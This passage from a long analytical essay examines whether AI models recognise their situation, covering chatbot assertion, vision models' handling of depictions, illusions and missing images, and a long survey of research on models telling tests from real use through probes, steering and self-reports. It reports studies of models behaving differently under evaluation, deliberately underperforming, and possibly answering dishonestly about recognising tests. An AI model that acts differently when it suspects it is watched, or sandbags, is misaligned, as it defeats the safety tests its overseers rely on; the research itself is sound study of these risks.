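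Other philosophers, such as Robert Brandom, put more weight on the responsibility a speaker takes on by asserting something. The speaker must defend the claim if challenged, or withdraw it if it is wrong. A chatbot can write a defence or a retraction, but it isn't obvious that it has taken responsibility for anything, particularly if it keeps no record of the conversation afterwards.

A functionalist would reply that intentions are identified by what they do. They select words for their expected effect, and they let a speaker notice when the wrong words come out. If a model has states that do both, the functionalist would call them intentions. There is some evidence that models can notice the wrong words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can distinguish text they intended to write from text they didn't by checking it against their earlier activations.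 This finding also bears on self-location, because the check depends on where the words came from and not only on which role they are labelled with. But it doesn't show that a model chooses its words for their effect on a hearer.

On the functionalist view, whether "I've thought of an object" works as an assertion depends on the system. A model with only the public transcript has no state that the sentence could report, so the sentence is only a move in the game. A model that has written "teapot" in its private notes does have such a state. Its later answers depend on the note, and it will name the teapot when the user gives up. If the sentence also serves to tell the user that the game can begin, it does most of what an assertion does.

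A sceptic who insists on literal intentions can grant all this and still call it role-play. An actor playing a magician's volunteer may really pick a card and remember it, but when she says "I've picked one", her character is speaking to the magician. The comparison helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because the actor knows she is on stage and could break off to warn the audience of a fire. To show that a chatbot is acting in this sense, the sceptic would have to show that it can tell its part from its real situation, which is more than the sceptic wants to grant.

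Shanahan and colleagues accept that the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once a chatbot can use tools such as email. A false email can cost someone money whether or not the model asserted anything. Whether the model could tell that it was writing to a real person is a separate question, and we can't answer it with a theory of assertion.

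## Does a vision model know that a picture is something people look at?

René Magritte's painting *La Trahison des images* shows a pipe above a French sentence that means "This is not a pipe". Someone who gets the joke recognises the pipe, treats it as a depiction rather than a real pipe, and knows that Magritte painted the sentence for people to read. A vision model might recognise the pipe without treating it as a depiction or knowing that the sentence was meant for readers. Treating an image as a depiction is a form of context recognition, because it means telling a picture of a scene from the scene itself. Knowing that someone made the picture or is looking at it means representing a person outside the picture. This knowledge would involve self-location only if the model also represented itself as a viewer.

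The format in which a model receives an image contains very little about the person who sent it. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical vision-language model as a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder usually divides the image into small patches and computes a vector for each. The connector converts these into image tokens, which are the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. In the models studied in *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), the image tokens come just before the user's question, and the language model then predicts text as usual. One common format consists of a label for the user, a slot for the image, the question and a label for the assistant. The user's label shows whose message the image came in, but nothing shows whether that person took the picture,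 has looked at it, or runs a program that forwards pictures nobody has seen.

### Reaching for pictures

Human infants recognise pictured objects before they know what to do with pictures. PsyPost's *Babies recognize real-life objects from pictures as early as 9 months* (2014) reports that nine-month-olds can learn about a toy from a photograph of it. But in four studies, DeLoache and colleagues found that babies of the same age touch and feel depicted objects as if they were real, and even try to pick them up off the page (*Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, 1998). Babies did this in both the United States and Ivory Coast, two very different societies. Infants can tell real objects from depictions at this age, so they were not simply mistaking the pictures for objects. By 19 months, babies pointed at the depicted objects instead of handling them.

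A child who points at a pictured shoe has stopped treating it as something to pick up, so she is probably treating it as a depiction. People also usually point to direct someone else's attention, which suggests that she takes the picture to be something people look at together. This second inference is less secure. Discover Magazine's *Why Do Babies Point?* describes research that links pointing to touch, and if pointing begins as a reach, a toddler might point at a picture without meaning to show it to anyone. Krehm, Onishi and Vouloumanos (2014) tested whether 9- and 11-month-olds understand pointing as communication, separately varying what the infant knew and what the person being shown the object knew. That separation matters because an infant might otherwise expect the other person to act on whatever the infant had noticed.

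Researchers also disagree about whether younger infants grasp at pictures or only explore them with their hands, partly because different researchers classify hand movements differently. In *Haptic Exploration of Depicted (2D) and Real (3D) Objects in 9-Month-Old Infants*, Shuwairi (2017) gave infants an object, its colour photograph and control pictures without an object. She suggests that actively examining pictures may help infants understand what depicted objects are.

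*PointVLA* (2025) describes a close parallel in robots. Researchers replaced a bottle of laundry detergent with a photograph of one on a screen. Two robot models that worked from ordinary camera images, OpenVLA and DexVLA, tried to grasp the pictured bottle, and DexVLA tried repeatedly. A third model, PointVLA, also received three-dimensional data and did not reach for the bottle.

This tests whether a system treats an image as a depiction, but both results have simpler explanations. The photograph looked much like real detergent from the robots' overhead camera, so the first two models may have lacked the information that the infants had. PointVLA could succeed just by detecting that the space was empty. It would then treat a photograph of detergent the same way as a bare conveyor belt, whereas a 19-month-old points at the photograph.

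Even without depth information, a model's activations may partly distinguish a thing from an imitation. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, often struggles to tell real objects from look-alikes. The researchers averaged CLIP's vectors for the real objects in each category, did the same for the look-alikes, and took the difference. They then averaged these differences over all categories but one and applied the result to the category left out. This helped CLIP separate real objects from look-alikes in image searches. CLIP's vectors therefore contain a distinction that carries over to new categories, even though CLIP often fails to use it. The distinction could still rest on something superficial, such as the backgrounds people tend to choose when photographing imitations. The result is also more relevant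 to whether a model recognizes imitations than to whether it understands depiction, because an imitation such as a wax apple is not a picture.

### How things look and how they are

Optical illusions may offer better evidence that a model knows about viewers. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A model that says "they look different but are the same length" may know something about the people who look at the figure, or it may have learned to write that sentence when the figure appears, since the sentence is common in books and on websites.

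*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) separated these possibilities with pictures that only resemble illusions. Ullman took ten well-known illusions and removed the trick from each. For instance, he drew Müller-Lyer arrows whose shafts actually differed greatly in length, and replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. He also made simplified control pictures and showed all the images to eight models. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the real illusions, but they also reported most of the imitations and some of the controls as illusions. The other five models did poorly throughout.

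When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the three leading models called all or nearly all of the imitations illusions. A cooperative person might also accept that premise, so the failures without the phrase are more informative. In those cases, the models recognised the type of figure and gave the usual explanation without checking whether it was true of the picture.

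*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) found the same problem by asking how each picture looked and how it really was. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could answer both questions correctly for genuine illusions. For fake illusions based on the same figures, they tended to be right about the appearance but wrong about the facts. A model that makes this mistake can use "looks" and "is" in the right places without having compared the appearance with anything.

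Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested whether the models just can't see small differences in size or shade. They altered illusions so that the usual answer became false, and made the same changes to pictures without the misleading surroundings. They asked whether two things were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and gave credit only if the model answered both questions correctly.

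| GPT-5's accuracy | Usual answer true | Usual answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion figure | 91.72% | 4.45% |
| Same comparison without the misleading surroundings | 96.55% | 52.24% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.27 points on the illusion figures but only 44.31 points on the plain ones. Some of the failure therefore comes from poor vision, but the drop was about twice as large when the figure was familiar. The cause differed between models. Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to weigh the image against what it had memorized, and its accuracy depended on how strong the alteration was. The Qwen2.5 models had more trouble detecting the differences.

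Newer models do better. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. When he asked which line was *actually* longer, or a similar question about the facts, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When he told it that the lines were equal and asked which one *looked* longer, it gave the illusory answer 87% to 89% of the time. Watanabe also drew reversed versions, in which the misleading elements favoured the other side. When Sonnet could reason in writing, 85% of its answers that named a side still followed the illusion, compared with the 50% expected from a model that just preferred the word "top".

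So for many figures, Sonnet's answers depend on the particular picture as well as on the name of the illusion. Sonnet might have a visual bias like the human one, which it can correct when asked for the facts. Or it might work out from the arrowheads what a person would report. Only the second explanation involves representing a viewer. Watanabe says his data can't distinguish a human-like bias from learned descriptions of how such figures look.

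Some of the answers clearly came from recognising the figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, but both models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time. They also reported apparent motion in altered versions of two patterns known for seeming to move, although the alterations should have removed the illusion. These false statements about what people see came from what people have written about similar pictures.

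Watanabe's results do not directly overturn Ullman's, because the drawings in which Watanabe included real differences lacked the misleading elements. Sonnet detected a 10% difference in those drawings in at least 99% of trials, but it might still miss the same difference when the lines have the arrowheads of a Müller-Lyer figure.

Testing models on everyday photographs avoids the famous illusions but makes it harder to tell why a model fails. Zhao and colleagues collected 650 photographs of real scenes that had misled people, for example because of a shadow or an object that blended into its background. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.39% of the questions about them correctly, and GPT-5.5 59.22%. Many of the questions are about what an object is or whether it is there, so the scores mostly measure recognition.

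### Describing a picture that nobody sent

A person who is asked "What does this X-ray show?" but isn't given the X-ray will ask for it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, every model described visual details, such as number plates and expiry dates, without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that are common in tests of vision models, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these invented images mirages.

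Mirages raise a more basic question than whether a model has any of the three abilities, which is whether it registers that it has received a picture at all. They also show that a correct answer proves little about recognition. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It beat both the leading vision models and the average radiologist on new questions by using patterns in how the questions were written.

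In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with black images and with real images unrelated to the question. One prompt asked only for an answer, and the other also asked the model to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank. They report failures as a share of all trials, including the quarter in which the image matched the question. Dividing that figure by 0.75 gives the share of unsuitable images that each model accepted.

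| Model | Asked only for an answer | Asked to classify the image too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 99.6% | 79% |

The stronger models could usually tell that an image was unsuitable, but seldom said so unless asked. Models also have little room to object when a prompt calls for only an answer, so the first column probably overstates how often these models would answer as if a missing picture were there in ordinary conversation.

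A model might produce a mirage because it is playing along with what the question assumes. One of Asadi's experiments counts against the idea that it is merely guessing. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. The model evidently processes being told that there is no picture differently from simply not being given one. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the wording of the question and another in which it forms an internal state like the one an image would have caused. They found that probes could detect mirage-like answers from the activations, but they present the existence of two kinds as a hypothesis.

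Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images, and show that the difference in their average loss (the training penalty for poor predictions) is

L(ignores images) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the information that the image V gives about the answer A once the question Q is known. The more predictable the answer is from the question, the less a model gains by using the image. For example, suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture?" is "yes" in 90% of the training examples. A model that ignores the X-rays and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.47 bits, and one that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of 0. If "yes" were right only half the time, the best model that ignored the images would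 have an average loss of 1 bit.

Ordinary training also contains no examples with a missing or mismatched image, so it never teaches the model what to do with one. Ahmed and colleagues added such examples. They first trained models to match questions with the right images. They then paired each question in turn with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and rewarded the models for declining to answer when the image was blank or wrong. The rate of mirages on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. After the training, however, one model also rejected between 3.5% and 25% of suitable images, depending on the training run.

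### People inside the picture

Other experiments test whether a model can work out what a person in the picture sees. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two levels of this task. At Level 1, the model must determine whether a figure in the scene can see a symbol. At Level 2, it must determine how the symbol looks from the figure's position, where a 6 might look like a 9.

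*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 24 models at Level 2 with pictures of a monkey looking at a card. The models correctly answered that the monkey had a different view 90.4% of the time, but correctly identified what it saw only 10.3% of the time. On a control task that required rotating the card, with no monkey in the picture, they scored 26.1%, about chance. If poor rotation were the only problem, the models should have guessed and scored near 26% on the monkey task too. Their lower score suggests that they tended to give a particular wrong answer, and the "egocentric bias" of the title suggests that this answer was the view from the camera.

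In the Director Task, a director on the far side of a set of shelves asks for an object, such as the largest block. The shelves hide some blocks from the director, so the right choice is the largest block the director can see. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) reports that in an earlier design by Zhang and colleagues, nine models made the correct move 12.0% of the time on average. When the researchers asked the models beforehand which blocks the director could see, the average rose to 59.3%. The models could apparently work out the director's view but often didn't use it unprompted. The added question also hints that the director's view matters, which may partly explain the higher score.

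These tasks require a model to represent viewers, but those viewers, such as the director on the far side of the shelves, are part of the scene and aren't looking at the picture. A model could pass by drawing lines from a figure's eyes to the objects, a strategy that the goggles test was designed to rule out in apes. It could also pass while treating the image as the scene itself, since someone standing in the room would give the same answers. One prompt in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* does mention a viewer outside the picture, by telling the model to consider "your own perspective as the viewer". But a model that then writes about its own perspective may just be repeating the prompt.

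### Varying the viewer

Nearly every image in a model's training data was made for people to look at. Whether a person has seen an image therefore hardly varies, and training gives the model little reason to represent it, as with AlphaZero and games. Security cameras are only a partial exception, since most of their footage is deleted and people put online only what they find worth showing. Ahmed and colleagues similarly say that images enter training datasets because they are noteworthy. Text does distinguish seen from unseen images, in sentences such as "nobody saw the footage until Monday". A model may therefore write sensibly about who has seen a picture without using that distinction when it processes images.

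An experimenter could keep the image the same and vary whether the user has already seen the scene. Suppose a photograph of a workshop shows a ladder lying across the middle of the floor and a frayed cable near the edge of the frame. The model receives it twice, each time with the question "What should I know?" One message says that the user has just taken the photograph, and the other says that it came from a camera nobody was watching. Someone who photographed the room has almost certainly noticed the ladder but may have missed the cable. The model should therefore concentrate on the cable in the first case and report both hazards in the second, without being told to consider what the user has seen.

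The researchers would also need pictures with the cable in the middle and the ladder at the edge, or the model could pass by treating cables as more urgent than ladders. In another control, they would replace the picture with a list of the objects in it. If the model then stopped favouring one hazard, its earlier preference must have depended on where things were in the picture. That would be reasonable evidence that it had combined this picture with information about who had looked at it, which none of the illusion tests provides.

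Even a clear success would leave several questions open. The two images are identical, so the model could learn about the viewer only from the message, and we would not find out whether it distinguishes seen from unseen pictures when nobody tells it. It might have learned from books on photography that people notice what is in the middle of a frame, and apply this as a rule about layout. The test also couldn't show self-location, because the same answer would be right whether or not the model represented itself as looking at the workshop. Finally, the researcher who chose the "unwatched" frame for the experiment would have seen it.

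## Can a language model tell a test from real use?

Language models process plenty of both tests and real requests, whereas vision models rarely process a picture that nobody has looked at. Developers run each language model through thousands of benchmark questions, which are standard test items with known answers, and customers then use it to fix code and draft letters. Its training text also includes many published benchmarks and a good deal of writing about how people test AI. Researchers can therefore easily find the contrast case that AlphaZero lacks, and evaluation awareness has become the best-studied form of context recognition in machines.

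Whether a model can tell a test from real use also matters in practice, because a safety test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. A model that can tell the difference might be careful only during tests, or careless during tests because nothing in them is real.

### Asking the models

Joe Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of this ability in 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half were chats, and half were agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Each half contained equal numbers of tests and real interactions. The researchers asked nine models, using five different wordings, whether each transcript came from a test, and had two people do the same task for comparison.

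Researchers usually report the results as an AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). Suppose a model gives every transcript a score for how much it resembles a test. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real interaction, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

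For example, if two tests score 0.8 and 0.4 and two real chats score 0.6 and 0.2, the test scores higher in three of the four test-chat pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards. Adding 0.1 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, which is useful because all the models in Needham's study answered "test" too often.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on agentic tasks, where human raters scored 0.996. On chats, the leading models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and the human raters scored 0.81. When models explained their answers, they mentioned formatting, artificial-looking web pages and the hidden strings that some security exercises use, and sometimes they named the benchmark. Recognising a familiar benchmark lets a model tell that it is being tested, but this wouldn't help it with a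 test in an unfamiliar form.

Newer models are somewhat better at telling a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The team chose questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could do little better than chance for another.

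The scores also depended on which model had written the transcript, not only on the purpose of the interaction. When six models judged transcripts of real use, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Authorship explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although it should have explained none. Replacing up to nine messages at the end of a transcript with new ones from the judging model didn't remove the effect.

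The wording of the question could even reverse the answer. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two tests built around practical work, one of them in software. Its average score for "test" was above 0.89 when it was asked about the origin of the interaction, but 0.05 or less on the same transcripts when it was asked about the motivation. Both answers are defensible, since someone who sets a real programming problem as a test wants to have it solved and to see how well the model solves it. A model may therefore be able to tell where a task came from and still treat it as ordinary work.

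None of these results shows self-location, because the judging model classifies a finished transcript, just as the two human raters did, who weren't taking the test.

### Remarks that nobody asked for

Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. This is better evidence than an answer to a question that they connect the idea with their own situation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) counted such remarks in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. A second language model played the user and simulated the output of any commands. The table shows how often two of Anthropic's models made such remarks.

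| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

These figures include passing and hypothetical mentions. The models often continued the task and later reasoned confidently as if it were real. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so its figure of zero isn't comparable with the others.

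Developers report similar remarks in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic's card for Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found them in up to a third of its runs with the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These rates, all for models from 2025, come from different scenarios, so they don't show which model is best at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that in 2026 an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable.

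The UK team also ran a close equivalent of Goldman's test with the identical twin. They took records of their staff's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had a language model summarise each task. They then had models carry out the same tasks in a simulated environment. Given one real and one simulated transcript, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at distinguishing the sabotage scenarios from everyday work, often because the stakes in those scenarios were so high.

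Souly and colleagues separate awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as from an implausible computer reply, from awareness that comes from the task. Their simulation removed most of the first kind but not the second. They argue that a test can still predict behaviour if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. That is right about prediction, but a model that suspects a test whenever the stakes are high will also suspect one in high-stakes real use, so its suspicion doesn't show that it can tell tests from real use.

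### A signal in the activations

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest that it is. To avoid this problem, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. Their most useful probe came from pairs of short texts that posed the same question, such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation, and answered it "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activations for one answer from those for the other to find a direction associated with testing. They could then score any new prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction.

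On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. Another probe reached 0.829, but its training data came from the same dataset. The researchers also used this dataset to choose the best layer for each probe, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

On four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception, the first probe classified between 37% and 100% of each set as tests. It also wrongly gave high scores to some maths questions from real users, because the questions resembled benchmark problems.

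Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. They concluded that evaluation awareness grows with size according to a power law, a regular mathematical relationship that would allow forecasts about larger models. But they plotted each score as its distance from chance:

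distance = |AUROC − 0.5|

An AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.3 are both 0.2 from chance, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 separates the two groups in reverse, usually giving real use the higher "test" score. A growing distance from chance therefore doesn't show that larger models represent testing more accurately. The researchers also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because they suspected that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

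In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen and compared more sizes within each family. The position in the table runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at its last layer. The last column shows how often a model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt came from a test, counting only answers clear enough to score.

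| Model and number of weights | Best probe's AUROC | Position of the best layer | Right answers when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |

The scores don't rise steadily with model size in Qwen, and they fall in Gemma. In both families, the signal was easiest to read in the late layers of the smaller models and in much earlier layers of the largest. The probe for the smallest Llama model scored highest, but that model's own answers were no better than guesses.

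Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction early, as an abstract property of the whole prompt. But for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, a simpler explanation fits the result better: the probe is picking up differences in the prompts' wording and symbols. This model has 48 layers, so a position of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek recorded the activations before that layer had combined information from different words. A probe can therefore separate the two sets of prompts there before the network has computed what they are for.

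### Purpose or format?

Benchmark questions differ in vocabulary and layout from what people usually type, which is a problem for all these studies. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate a prompt's purpose from its format. Her design crosses purpose (testing a model or helping a user) with format (benchmark or casual), which gives four groups.

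An invented question about why ice floats illustrates the four groups. In the first, a science benchmark contains the question "Why does ice float on water?" with four lettered answers. In the second, a parent types "why do ice cubes float, my son wants to know". In the third, someone rewrites the parent's question with four lettered answers. In the fourth, an examiner who means to grade the reply types "hey, how come ice floats?" A probe that detects purpose should classify the first and fourth as tests, while one that detects format should classify the first and third as tests.

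Devbunova took the first group from three standard benchmarks and the second from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. She selected the users' prompts to match the benchmark questions in length. For the third group, a language model rewrote users' questions as benchmark items, and she then checked the rewritten items for answers the model had accidentally filled in. The fourth group consisted of opening lines from MuTual, a collection for testing how well models follow dialogues.

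She trained one probe on only the first two groups, as is usual, and another on all four. Both probes used the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests.

| Format and purpose | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual format, real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
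| Benchmark format, real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual format, test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe's classifications matched the format of the prompts almost perfectly. When Devbunova made users' prompts sound academic but kept their free form, the probe classified practically none of them as tests, so structures such as lettered options mattered more than a formal tone. The results were much the same at every layer she examined. A probe's high score at telling benchmark questions from ordinary chats is therefore poor evidence that a model represents the purpose of a prompt.

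It is less clear that the usual probe misclassified the rewritten questions. If someone sends you a question about ice with four lettered answers, it is reasonable to guess that it's a test. Once rewritten, the parent's question could match the benchmark item word for word. Only its history would then make it real use, and no reader could recover that history from the prompt. Format is often good evidence of purpose, and a person who relies on it may still understand what tests are.

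The second probe's success is also hard to interpret. Each of the four groups of prompts came from a different source or had been processed differently, and the probe was trained and tested on the same four groups. It may have learned to recognise opening lines from MuTual and the style of the model that rewrote prompts. A single line of dialogue doesn't reveal that it belongs to a test, so a score of 100% on that group suggests that the probe recognised the collection. Devbunova describes this group as a proxy. Her results show that the usual method can't establish evaluation awareness, though she doesn't claim that it is absent.

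*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same four groups to test how models themselves classify prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. A Gemma model that had scored 0.676 on Needham's chats fell to 0.508. Much of models' apparent ability to recognize tests in ordinary chats may therefore depend on format too.

The same study also contains the best reply to Devbunova. When the researchers paraphrased prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, some models' answers got much worse, with one Gemma model's accuracy falling from 57.5% to 33.8%. But probes trained on the original prompts still separated the rewritten ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so they hadn't depended on the exact wording. They may still have depended on subject matter, which paraphrasing preserves. If the test half of a collection tends to cover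 different topics from the other half, a probe can tell the two apart however the questions are reworded.

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that classified Needham's chats well did no better than others on Devbunova's four groups, and the probes on their activations weren't clearly better either. This fits Devbunova's worry, because the measures should agree more if they all track recognition of tests.

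### What steering adds

A signal in the activations might have no effect on what a model does. Heidari and colleagues examined activations, outputs and steering together in six open models with 7 billion to 49 billion weights. They took the probe's direction from 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task, with the model talking to "a real user" in one version and "an AI evaluator" in the other. In at least one layer of every model, the probe distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

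They then had each model write 3,000 responses to questions from the honesty benchmark. GPT-5.4 graded these from 0 (no sign that the model suspected a test) to 3 (the model adapted its behaviour to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses got a 0. The probe barely predicted which responses scored higher, with correlations below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, random directions predicted the scores at least as well.

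The comparison couldn't easily have found a strong link between what models represent and what they write, which limits what the apparent gap between them shows. Every prompt came from a test, so the probe could only compare more and less test-like tests, and almost all the responses had the same grade. Still, the result shows that a model not mentioning testing is weak evidence that its activations contain no signal of it.

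Adding the direction to the activations had a clearer effect. Heidari and colleagues did this in four of the models, and pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average grade in three. The largest increases were about 1.5 points in an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, 0.7 in the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 in the larger one. The fourth model gave irregular results and sometimes produced no text.

The direction can cause a model to write about tests, but this doesn't show that it makes the model believe it is in one. Activations that arise when a model processes the word "evaluator" probably also make related words more likely in its output. A belief should also affect choices that don't involve those words, just as the edits to Othello-GPT's internal board changed which moves it predicted.

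An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows that steering results can also mislead. They told Llama-3.3-70B to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to reverse the drop by steering. Directions from their own probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. The best of 15 directions from a commercial tool recovered 25%, and the tool's labels linked several of the 15 to testing or deception. But a direction labelled as Japanese emoticons and cute expressions recovered about 22%. It may just have disrupted the instruction to do badly, presumably without leading the model to treat the test as over. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

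Nayan and colleagues tested whether steering affects other behaviour, using random directions for comparison. They steered a Llama model at three layers and gave it 200 harmful requests. Steering towards "test" raised the rate at which it complied by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards "real use" lowered it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect. This is the strongest of the steering results, because a model can comply with a harmful request without mentioning tests. A natural reading is that the model treated harm in a test as less serious, which would be a kind of regard for the stakes.

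Another of their experiments makes that reading less certain. They added a sentence to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average was 18.0% without the sentence, 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real, and 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the response. Mentioning grading made models more careful on average, whereas steering towards "test" had made the Llama model less careful. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average and the other comes from a single model. But they suggest that steering towards "test" isn't the same as telling a model that it is being graded. The direction could also contain another difference between the training pairs that affects compliance.

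Results are easier to interpret when researchers train the difference between test and real-use behaviour into the model themselves. Devbunova describes a study by Tim Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during evaluations and then found a direction whose removal suppressed that behaviour. Because they had created the behaviour, they knew what a successful intervention should change. Their study shows that steering can work on a distinction between tests and real use, but it doesn't show whether models trained in the ordinary way make that distinction.

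### How far to trust a model's own report

Asking a model whether it is being tested can give it the idea that it is. The Decoder reports that in Needham's study, the control question alone sometimes alerted a model to the test. The AUROC removes this effect only if the question raises all scores about equally. If the question mostly makes unclear cases of real use look suspicious, it lowers the AUROC and makes the model seem worse at telling tests from real use than it is. *EvalDetectBench* includes three indirect questions, such as whether the conversation seems to have arisen naturally, but these also ask the model to judge a conversation that it would otherwise have continued.

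Training also changes how often a model shows signs of suspecting a test. Heidari and colleagues studied the Olmo models at several stages of training. The larger model showed some sign of suspicion in 0.9% of its responses when it had only learned to predict text, and in 6.1% by the end of its training to reason. The internal signal also became clearer when the model first learned from example conversations, but its direction hardly changed afterwards (a similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical). The later rise in remarks may therefore come more from a habit of thinking aloud about the prompt than from better recognition. A developer who penalised such remarks could also make them disappear without changing what the model recognises.

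A model that knew it was in a test might also answer "real use" dishonestly, if it had a reason to hide what it knew. That answer therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the assumption that models answer this question honestly.

These doubts would matter less if models could report their internal states accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this with a method called concept injection. The researchers recorded a model's activations for text with a certain feature, such as being in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for similar text without that feature. They then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.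 Because they knew what they had added, they could check the model's answer against its actual state.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even when the researchers used the best layer and strength. In some successful trials, it reported that something had been added before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have worked this out by reading its own output. This is some evidence of introspection.

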